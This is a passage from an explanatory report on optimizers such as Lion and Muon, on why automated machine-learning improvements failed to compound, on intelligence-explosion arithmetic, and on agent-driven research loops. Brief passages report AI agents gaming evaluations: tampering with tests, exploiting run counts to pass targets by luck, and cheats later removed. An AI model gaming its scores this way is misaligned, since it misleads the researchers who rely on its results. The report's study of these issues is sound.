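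Lion needs a smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay than AdamW because its updates are larger. It works best with large batches. For an image Transformer, the best batch size was 4,096 images, compared with 256 for AdamW. Chen and colleagues warn that Lion probably has no advantage at batch sizes below 64. They also found little or no gain on convolutional networks and on very large, high-quality datasets, and a smaller gain when training images were heavily distorted. The result on large, high-quality datasets matters most because developers train large language models on that kind of data.

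### What careful tuning does to a speed-up

By 2025, researchers had claimed that several new optimizers trained language models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these claims to comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

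Suppose a new optimizer reaches a loss of 3.20 after 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 20 billion, so the new optimizer's designers report a speed-up of two. If a better learning rate gets AdamW there in 12 billion tokens, the true speed-up is 1.2. Giving both optimizers identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing the runs halfway is also misleading, because the loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls towards the end.

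Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers separately. They varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no further change helped. They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and training length, then used the results to choose settings for models of up to 1.2 billion weights. The training runs used between one and eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight.

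No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew. Its remaining advantage was that it used less memory.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models in an independent comparison. Lion did poorly with small batches, which they attribute to signs being sensitive to noise. With larger batches, stronger weight decay or a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, it could beat AdamW on a model with 124 million weights. The advantage disappeared at 720 million weights, even with batches of a million tokens. Chen and colleagues had reported a twofold speed-up on a model of almost the same size, though with different data and training settings. The best optimizers at this size were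 AdEMAMix and MARS, two hand-designed variations on AdamW.

These two studies tuned Lion independently and reached the same conclusion, so that conclusion is fairly secure for models of up to about a billion weights. Neither study tested Lion on image models, where its reported gains were larger.

### Muon, a rival that people designed

The fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' study all treated a layer's weights as a matrix, whereas Adam and Lion treat each weight separately. The most widely used of these is Muon, from which Celo2 borrows its evening-out step. That step brings the strengths of all the directions in the average gradient matrix $M$ close to one. Computing the strengths exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a cheaper calculation five times:

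$$M\leftarrow aM+b\,(MM^{\top})M+c\,(MM^{\top})^2M.$$

Each round turns a strength $s$ into $as+bs^3+cs^5$. With $a=1.5$, $b=-0.5$ and $c=0$, a strength of 0.9 becomes 0.99 after one round and 1.00 after five, while a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.15 after one round and 0.66 after five. Muon uses different constants, which raise small strengths faster.

*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework in which Muon and Lion both choose the step expected to reduce the loss most for its size. They measure that size differently. Lion's sign rule uses the largest change to any single weight, while Muon uses the most that the change to the weight matrix can stretch an input.

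The search that produced Lion had little chance of finding an optimizer like Muon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their program space favoured methods similar to Adam and lacked the functions to build advanced ones such as Shampoo, the hand-designed optimizer that won AlgoPerf. Shampoo was an early step in the research that led to Muon.

Muon's speed-up is modest in controlled tests. Wen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.3 times for small models but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, where Muon no longer improved results on language tests. They extrapolated that it would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below AdEMAMix and MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute this disagreement largely to the smaller batches in Semenov's study and to differences in tuning.

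Later work has partly revised the forecast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) confirms the gain of about 10% at 1.2 billion weights. But a variant that fixes the overall size of weight matrices instead of using weight decay saved 20% to 30%, and more in longer runs. At 8 billion weights it finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, though people had picked the settings for both runs by hand.

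*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small models, and Muon won every comparison with equal data. With equal training time, it won on images but lost on language, because the standard version of its calculation took up more than half of that time. Better code would reduce that share, and Wen and colleagues put the overhead of well-implemented matrix methods at under 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. With a single randomly chosen setting, it fell 13.7% short of the best result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. Li and colleagues tested many optimizers on models of up to a billion weights and found no overall winner. The matrix methods kept their advantage most reliably across tasks but required more computation per step.

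### What large models use

Several developers have nevertheless chosen Muon for their largest training runs. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lists three recent mixture-of-experts models with openly available weights:

| Model | Weights | Weights active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
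| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion |

All three used Muon for the matrix-shaped weights. The paper reports that developers of leading open models of this type released since 2025 have used Muon as their main optimizer in every case where they disclosed their methods. DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster convergence and better stability. Stability matters because a sudden jump in the loss can ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars. Kimi K2 was trained with a version of Muon that also limits attention scores, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that its training on 15.5 trillion tokens had no such jumps.

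These runs used roughly 480 to 700 tokens per active weight, far beyond the range of the controlled studies, where Wen and colleagues mostly stopped at about 160. Developers working at this scale have claimed that Muon is twice as efficient as AdamW, but nobody has published a comparison at this scale with both optimizers tuned as carefully as in the smaller studies. Muon's advantage also seems limited to the main training run. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the two optimizers performed almost identically when fine-tuning finished models, as long as Muon's learning rate was about a third of AdamW's.

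AdamW is still widely used, and Ranganath called it the dominant optimizer for language models in May 2026. But *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that, among the highest-scoring language models with a disclosed optimizer, Muon and its variants are now more common than AdamW. None of these models use Lion or any other optimizer.

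## Why the gains did not compound

Lion could train some networks faster than AdamW, but it could not generate a better optimizer. Most designs found by automated search had the same limitation. For gains to compound, the improved system has to make the next search faster or choose better candidates for it. This benefit must also outweigh the growing difficulty of finding anything new.

### The arithmetic of repeated improvement

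The sums are easiest with logarithmic gains, because successive gains then add up. A logarithmic gain of 0.2 makes a system $e^{0.2}=1.22$ times as good. Suppose the first round of improvement yields a gain of $g$, and each later round yields $r$ times as much as the one before. If $r$ is below 1, the total approaches a limit:

$$g+gr+gr^2+\dots=\frac{g}{1-r}.$$

With $g=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, the rounds yield gains of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, and the total approaches 0.4. The system never becomes more than 1.49 times as good as it was at the start. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

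| $r$ | Improvement after ten rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 times | 1.22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.49 times | 1.49 times |
| 0.9 | 3.7 times | 7.4 times |
| 1 | 7.4 times | none |
| 1.2 | 180 times | none |

Only the last row shows compounding in the full sense, with gains that grow from round to round. The formula counts rounds but leaves out how long each one takes. It also assumes that $r$ stays constant, though no real process could keep it constant forever.

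Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) borrows a similar ratio from nuclear physics. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, rising 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down. At earlier control rod settings, with a slightly lower ratio, the level had risen a little and then flattened out. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as an illustration, because uranium, unlike an AI, cannot search for ways around an obstacle. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to take off, with few cases in between. Architecture search and learned optimizers fit his prediction of stalling, but they can't test his prediction of takeoff because none of them came near the threshold.

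### When discoveries get harder

The value of $r$ depends on how fast researchers improve relative to how fast the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, illustrate this with AI systems that write research papers. They start with one system that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the system's efficiency, and each doubling lets the same computers run twice as many systems. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. By the formula above, those times add up to $2/(1-0.75)=8$ months, when the model predicts infinite progress, so physical limits would have to stop the process before then.

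To apply this to real research, Eth and Davidson use a quantity called the returns to research, written here as $\rho$. It is the number of times software doubles in quality or efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, each doubling of software takes

$$2^{1/\rho-1}$$

times as long as the one before. For $\rho=0.7$, that is 35% longer each time, and for $\rho=3$ it is 37% shorter. A value of $\rho$ below 1 does not cap the total, as a value of $r$ below 1 does. Progress continues but keeps slowing down.

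The research group Epoch estimated $\rho$ at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, the field and decade in which architecture search flourished. Its central estimate for computer chess was 0.8. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates 1.07 for the efficiency of AI systems in use, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ranges include values above and below 1, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive. Computing power also grew fast in those years, so some of the gains may be due to hardware.

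If the estimate for image recognition is about right, diminishing returns alone don't explain why the gains from architecture search failed to compound. The threshold of $\rho=1$ applies only when doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research effort. If it instead multiplies the effort by $2^f$, each doubling takes $2^{1/\rho-f}$ times as long as the last. With $\rho=1.4$ and full feedback ($f=1$), each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before. With $f=0.1$, it takes 53% more. An image classifier does no research, so its $f$ is close to zero, though it may slightly reduce the compute needed for later experiments if it takes less compute to train.

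### A gain in one part of the process

Some systems do speed up research, but only one part of it. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the overall effect. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

In a ten-week project where choosing the architecture takes one week, a search that is ten times as fast cuts the total to 9.1 weeks, a speed-up of 1.10. Making the search ten times as fast again saves less than a tenth of a week. Each round therefore yields about a tenth of the previous round's gain, so $r$ is about 0.1, even though the search speeds up by the same factor each time. An instant search would still leave nine weeks of work, so the speed-up can never exceed 1.11.

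Amdahl's law treats the remaining work as fixed, but researchers can move to whatever the machines cannot do, and extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. Tadepalli allows for both. If machines can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, the most that they can multiply research output is

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how well one task can stand in for another. With $\sigma=0$, the formula gives Amdahl's limit, which is 1.11 when machines do a tenth of the tasks. With the paper's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is 1.31. In both cases, making the machines more efficient at the tasks they already do brings research closer to the limit but doesn't raise it. Only automating more tasks does that.

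### Optimizers that trained optimizers

Architecture search had almost no feedback of this kind. An image network could not serve as the controller. The recurrent cell from the first controller search could have been used in the next controller, but the NASNet team did not use it. There was a little indirect feedback, since many language models use SwiGLU, which includes Swish, a function found by search, and people now ask language models to propose architectures. But most of SwiGLU's benefit seems to come from its gate, so the search contributed very little to those models.

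A learned optimizer is a better candidate, because it is a neural network that another optimizer has to train. Designers normally use Adam for this. If the learned optimizer did the job better than Adam, it could train a better successor, which could then train an even better one.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, ran this loop once. They used Adam to meta-train an optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, then used that optimizer to meta-train new ones from random starting weights. None of the 6,000 tasks resembled meta-training. For the first 10,000 steps, the new optimizers improved about as fast as they did with Adam at a tuned learning rate, but then they got worse. The team suspected that this happened because no run in the learned optimizer's own meta-training had lasted more than about 10,000 steps. The learned optimizer also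 made no progress until the researchers limited the size of the gradients it received, as they had been doing with Adam.

"Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute: Training more effective learned optimizers ..." compares a learned optimizer training itself to the moment when a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can first compile itself. The comparison is apt because compiling itself shows that a compiler is complete, but not that it is improving. The learned optimizer only roughly matched Adam for a while, so using it to train itself produced no gain that the next round could build on.

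A few months later, the same group removed Adam from the process. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues started with ten optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, a program picked two of the ten, tested both on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned another of the ten as trainer. The run took ten days on 500,000 processor cores.

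At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly, because the optimizers training them were no better. After some days they matched Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. Training then sped up, and the best of them outperformed Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task. Metz and colleagues describe this process as a positive feedback loop, and the system as one of the first in machine learning to speed up its own learning by training itself.

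The feedback was real, but most of the acceleration could have come from catching up with existing methods. An optimizer with random weights is nearly useless, so almost any improvement makes it a much better trainer. Evidence of compounding would be gains that kept growing after the optimizers had passed the best existing methods, and the experiment doesn't show that. The team tested the optimizers only on the kinds of task used to train them, and the tasks stayed the same throughout, so there was less and less left to gain. The team also did not report how well Adam would have done as the trainer with the same amount of computation. People still supplied the tasks, the layout of the optimizers and the rule for choosing between them.

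Later learned optimizers did not build on this loop. VeLO's progress came mainly from more computation and more tasks, and ELO still needed a hand-designed teacher.

### Five explanations

There are at least five possible reasons why the gains did not compound, some suggested by researchers and forecasters and others inferred from the record. Several can be true at once. Narrow search spaces are the best-supported explanation for architecture search, and the compute needed for evaluation is the best-supported one for learned optimizers. The evidence about money is the weakest.

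### Search spaces full of good designs

Researchers built the search spaces from designs that already worked. In Yang and colleagues' sample of random networks from the DARTS space, the best was only half a percentage point more accurate than the average. A perfect search of that sample would have gained that half point, and a second search would have gained nothing, so $r$ would have been zero however good the proposal method was. Somebody had to design a new space to make further progress.

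Gains did not compound in wider search spaces either, which weakens the explanation that narrow spaces were the cause. AutoML-Zero found only methods people already knew, and the searches behind Primer and Lion had to start from human designs to make progress.

Schmidhuber removed the restriction. From 1994 he built learners whose programs, written in a general-purpose language, could change any part of themselves, including the part that made the changes. A surrounding procedure, the success-story algorithm, pushed them towards changes that earned more reward per unit of time. He reports that the learners did well in difficult experiments, when computing cost 100,000 times as much as it does today. No runaway improvement followed, and he considers self-improving software practical only now that computing is cheap. Removing the limits on what programs can change also removes the ceiling on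 improvement, but good programs are so rare among all the possible ones that finding them takes far more computation.

### Searches that began from nothing

Most searches kept the winning design and discarded everything else. The next controller started with random weights, and the next evolutionary run started with a new population. Any general lessons carried over only through the researchers, who used them to design the next search space.

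Yudkowsky describes natural selection in much the same way. It produced *Homo erectus*, but it did not then use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations. He expected that an AI, by contrast, could use each improvement immediately in its next search. He also allows that this might not be enough. For example, an optimizing compiler run on its own code becomes faster, but it still makes only the same optimizations, so running it on itself repeatedly brings no further gains.

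Keeping knowledge from earlier searches would not have helped much in the spaces people usually searched, because random search already did about as well as DARTS there. Google's Vizier did carry results from one tuning study to the next, but only to optimize a fixed target. Losing knowledge between searches probably mattered more in large spaces such as Lion's, where nearly all programs were useless and knowing roughly which ones were worth trying would have saved a great deal of computation.

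### The cost of a reliable test

The quality of a search is limited by the quality of its test, and the test that matters is a full training run of a large model. Metz and colleagues wanted their 2020 optimizer to train networks such as ResNets and Transformers. They write that training the optimizer on such models was computationally infeasible, so they used tasks in which a training step took less than a tenth of a second. Even this took about a month on 60,000 processor cores and used around 200 megawatt-hours of electricity. On a ResNet trained on downsized ImageNet images, the learned optimizer did slightly worse than Adam and gradient descent with momentum, with only the learning rate tuned for each.

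The computing power needed for testing limits how many rounds a self-improvement loop can run. Small tests can also pick the wrong design, since the one that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale. Both problems get worse if informative experiments have to grow with the largest models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra research labour can replace computing power at AI companies. Labour replaces it easily in the paper's baseline model, but hardly at all in a second model where experiments must grow with the largest models, so more ideas are of little use there without more computers to test them. The paper had limited data on research computing and wages. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence mixed because it is unclear whether experiments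 have to grow in this way.

There are reasons to doubt that the gains would have compounded even if tests had needed less computation. ENAS cut the computation needed for search by a factor of thousands without starting a loop in which each gain helped produce the next, but this case is not decisive because sharing weights between designs makes their rankings unreliable. The search for efficient networks is clearer evidence, since its tests needed little computation and were fairly reliable. The resulting networks played no part in finding the next ones, so the gain came only once. Eth and Davidson add that better software also reduces the computation experiments need, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computation.

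### A small share of the work

Architecture is only one part of AI software, which Eth and Davidson also take to include the training algorithm, data, hyperparameters, fine-tuning, prompting and the tools built around a finished model. Architecture search normally held most of these other parts fixed, although they often mattered more. For example, most of Bello and colleagues' improvement to ResNet-200 came from changes to training. By Amdahl's law, even perfect automation of a small part of the work speeds up the whole only slightly. Chan and colleagues note that computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips. They think AI could be different because of how much of the next generation's development the machines would do.

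The explanation that the improvable part was too small doesn't fit optimizers well. Every neural network needs an optimizer, and training takes much of the time in many projects. If training takes 80% of the time, an optimizer that is twice as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of $1/(0.2+0.4)=1.67$. VeLO was aimed at this kind of gain, but it fell short because it became unreliable on large models.

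### Larger models paid better

While researchers searched for better designs, companies bought more computing power. Eth and Davidson report that the computation used to train the most powerful systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A successful search for efficiency typically yields a one-time gain of two to four times. A company could get as much extra effective computation by waiting a year and spending more, without having to trust a new design. On a smaller scale, AmoebaNet's gain over NASNet-A also came mostly from size.

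They also suggest that methods that rely on raw computation have done so well for decades because computing power grew exponentially while the number of researchers grew much more slowly. If computing power were fixed and the supply of research labour grew rapidly, methods that rely on careful design might do better. On this view, automated design was a poor investment for its time but might be worthwhile under other conditions. This is an argument about incentives, but they don't support it with figures for what companies spent on search and on scale.

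Growth in spending should also have made search more attractive. A method that saves 10% is worth \$10 million on a \$100 million training run, and developers of very large models adopted Muon once it looked better than AdamW. The most ambitious attempts at a loop were also well funded. Google supplied half a million processor cores for the self-training experiment in 2021 and about 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO a year later. Competition for money may explain why few other groups tried, but it doesn't explain why these two projects led to no further round of machine-made improvement.

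## How language models changed the search loop

The search that produced Lion had to start with copies of AdamW because random programs were much worse. A large language model can write AdamW and many related published optimizers because its training text included research papers and code. It can therefore do several jobs in the search loop that people or much simpler programs used to do.

Most visibly, proposals now come as ordinary code. The NASNet controller could only choose from 13 operations that people had listed, but a language model can rewrite any line of a training program, so the search space is whatever the programming language can express. Zoph and Le had to write repair rules in advance for child networks that wouldn't run, whereas a language model can read the error message, correct its code and try again. It can also examine the whole loss curve from a finished training run,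 write down a possible explanation and design the next experiment to check it, while REINFORCE reduced each run to a single reward.

The rest of the loop has changed little. Somebody still has to choose a score, and a program still has to train each candidate to find out how good it is. Many systems also keep evolutionary selection and use the language model in place of random mutation. But a model that edits the training program may find ways to raise the score without improving the network. This risk is new, because a controller that chooses filter sizes cannot tamper with its own test.

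### From EvoPrompting to AlphaEvolve

EvoPrompting (2023) applied this idea to neural networks. The system prompts a language model with the code of several good networks, trains the new network it writes, and adds the best new networks to the pool of examples. One of its three designers, David So, had led the searches behind the Evolved Transformer and Primer. Later that year, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a similar loop for mathematics. A language model rewrote one function in a short program, and a second program ran it and scored the output. FunSearch found an eight-dimensional cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) larger than any known before.

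In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI used a language model to write rules for training language models on people's preferences between answers. Its Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), built with the University of British Columbia, keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Sakana AI reports that this raised their score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. An agent that is better at coding may also be better at improving itself, so this loop has some of the feedback that architecture search lacked. But it changes only the software around the language model, not the model's weights.

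AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended FunSearch's method from single functions to whole programs. Its targets included kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the process that produces its successors. But a 1% reduction is very weak feedback, and the same kernel cannot be made 23% faster many times over.

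### One file, five minutes, one number

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a far simpler version of the loop that anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run. Only three of its files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and nobody changes it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure, and is the only file the agent edits. The third contains plain English instructions to the agent, which the user writes and improves. Xie and colleagues said that architecture search moved human effort up a level. With *autoresearch*, it has moved up again, to describing how to do research.

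Every experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, then measures its bits per byte on unseen text. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps its change. If not, it restores the previous version. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. With invented scores, the start of a night might go like this:

| Change to the training file | Bits per byte | What the agent does |
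|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | records the starting score |
| Raise the learning rate by a fifth | 0.996 | keeps it |
| Add two layers | 1.003 | undoes it |
| Double the batch size | none, because the processor runs out of memory | reads the error and rewrites the code |
| Double the batch size, processed in two halves | 0.995 | keeps it |

The time limit allows a fair comparison between very different changes, since a larger model has to make up for its slower training. It also makes the test a proxy evaluation, like those in earlier architecture searches. Adding two layers gave a worse result here because each step took longer and the model trained on less text, but it might have given a better one in an hour-long run. Karpathy also points out that scores from different chips are not comparable, because a faster chip fits more training into five minutes.

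The package is a cut-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's software for training a small chatbot, and his best-known result came from a longer run on nanochat itself. Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) adds that the agent worked on 12-layer models, and that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The larger model's "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. This measure is the time eight H100 processors need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a fixed set of tests.

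The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) makes it possible to compare this with what people had achieved in the preceding weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Time to GPT-2 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Starting point, 24 layers | 3.04 |
| February 2 | 26 layers, arithmetic in eight-bit numbers | 2.91 |
| February 5 | Larger batches | 2.76 |
| March 4 | Different training text | 2.02 |
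| March | About 20 changes found by the agent | 1.80 |

The agent's 20 changes together saved more time than either of the February entries. But switching to another dataset saved 27%, more than twice as much as the agent did, and in the published version of autoresearch the agent may not edit the file that contains the data. Architecture search usually kept the data fixed too.

The successful changes were modest. They included scaling factors in attention, regularization where it had been missing, the constants in AdamW's running averages and the size of the initial weights. Karpathy had tuned this code himself for some time, so it is notable that a program still found so much to improve. But most of these are hyperparameters, and a tuning service such as Vizier could have set them once somebody had thought to list them.

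The largest model in the test is still tiny. *nanochat* puts its training run at about $4\times10^{19}$ operations, and GPT-3 took roughly 8,000 times as many in 2020. The software company Apidog reports that later changes from the same system cut the time to 1.65 hours, again at 24 layers. Kahn also writes that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on a model for company data and reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments. Lütke's figure comes from a social media post and gives little indication of how strong the starting model was.

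Long runs also depended on the model and the software around it. According to Latent Space, one user found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not follow an instruction to loop forever, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept going for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to adopt the method, with many agents tuning small models and testing the best ideas on larger and larger ones. The Lion team chose among its programs in much the same way.

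### Agents against the public record

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, considers the results of AlphaEvolve and autoresearch anecdotal. It sees better evidence in public challenges on which people have made steady progress, because an agent's contribution can be compared with theirs. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

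Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the results of one company's system on the speedrun and two other tasks. The system follows many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and rechecks each apparent gain for luck and cheating.

| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch's five-minute task, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
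| NanoGPT speedrun, seconds of training | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| 235 kernels, average score | 0.699 | 0.754 |

On the kernel test, 0.5 stands for well-optimized ordinary code and 1 for the estimated limit of the hardware, so the system closed 18% of the remaining gap. The speedrun gain is under 3%, but people had already set 83 records there. On the five-minute task, the previous best came from a joint effort by dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive removed some minor cheats from that solution to make the comparison fair. It estimates that the new program trains to the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as the joint effort's solution.

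One of the system's largest finds was a change to the architecture. In a talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said the system gave the model a table of learned values for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. A formula turns each pair into a row number. In a toy version with 4,096 rows, tokens 120 and 900 might give $120\times31+900=4620$, and subtracting 4,096 leaves row 524. The model mixes that row into its attention values and learns how much weight to give it. Looking up a row takes almost no time, so the model learns about common phrases with little computation. The idea builds on known techniques, but it goes beyond tuning numerical settings that people have listed.

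In another run, Recursive's system started from a plain Transformer trained with AdamW and improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the joint effort. The result is hard to interpret because, as Recursive concedes, the language models may already have known many of the public tricks. The system may have combined known techniques well more than it discovered new ones.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested that by cutting the agents off from the internet. The company gave 18 language models a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and mostly rewards better optimizers. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps to train a network with 124 million weights, and people had already reduced that to 2,600. Each of the 153 runs used eight H200 processors, and some lasted more than a week.

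| Language model | Best after one day (steps) | Best overall (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and took more than seven further days to make the other half. This looks like the diminishing returns of any search, and nothing in the set-up improved the agent itself during the search.

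No run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes were better ways of rescaling updates, limits on the size of weights, learning rates that stayed high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end, all similar to published work. Nearly all the models proposed the same good ideas, but they differed in how carefully they experimented. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, which a simple rule of keeping or discarding each change on its own would miss.

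In earlier trials, some models had exploited the choice of how many runs to count so that they could pass the target by luck. Prime Intellect therefore required eight runs for a new record, with random seeds that the agent could not alter. The average loss also had to be far enough below the target that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Autoresearch in its basic form has no such protection, so a single lucky run is enough for the agent to keep a useless change.

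Agents have done much worse when asked for an idea of their own. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an evaluation by Epoch in which agents had to match the gain from a recent human invention that their models had never seen. The invention was a training technique in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts reached 15% of its gain, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The evaluation covered only one invention, and a different one might have suited the agents better. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into leaderboards where the useful ideas are already in the literature.

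### Agents that design architectures

ASI-Arch (2025), from a group of researchers in China, was an early attempt to automate architecture research as a whole. Its agents ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs for linear attention, a form of attention in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The paper's title described the work as an "AlphaGo moment", which was premature. The models had at most a few hundred million weights, and each design's score depended partly on a rating from another language model. With so many candidates and such small differences between them, some would also have scored higher by chance.

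*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents two systems from Meta. In one, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange standard building blocks into networks with a few million weights. The researchers then tested the best arrangements in larger networks, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Some of the 14 resulting designs are Transformers. Others also use Mamba layers, which carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of comparing every token with every other.

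At 1 billion weights, the best Transformer was 2.4% more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2 design, and the best hybrid was 3.8% more accurate. These gains are larger than the half point that Zhao and colleagues measured for squared ReLU at a similar size, though the tests were different. The agents' designs also beat those that Composer had found without agents. Pepe and colleagues report that one of the Transformers scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2 as computation grows. This is the most valuable result if it holds, but also the least certain, because small runs don't reliably predict the slope of a scaling curve.

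AIRA-Design gave 20 agents the harder task of writing new attention mechanisms for long inputs. On two tasks from a standard benchmark, their designs came within 2.3% (document matching) and 2.6% (text classification) of the best human designs but did not beat them. The agents did better at writing training scripts. One that used Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte on the autoresearch task, lower than any previously published result.

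*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* divides the work differently. Its system, AgentNAS, has a language model design a network and then build a search space around it, which a conventional search explores:

1. The language model studies the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with its own training recipe. It sees the results and tries again, for at most 160 networks. The best becomes the seed.
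2. The language model cuts the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each.
3. Evolution with ageing, as in AmoebaNet, tests up to 160 combinations of these modules.

Twenty slots with eight options each allow about $10^{18}$ networks. When the language model made a slot for every operation, the space grew to about $10^{90}$ networks, too many to search. AgentNAS automates this trade-off between flexibility and a searchable size, which people used to make by hand for every new search space.

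The test covered 17 tasks, from classifying images to solving physics equations, with networks small enough to train on one 11-gigabyte graphics processor. AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of the tasks. The seed alone beat all published baselines on 10, and the conventional search then improved it on most tasks. The search cut the error on Spherical, a difficult image task, from 45.1% to 38.7%, but found nothing better than the seed on two other tasks. Language models improved their designs quickly and then stopped making progress, and switching to evolution at that point brought further gains. A language model tends to propose plausible whole designs and does not systematically test how the parts combine.

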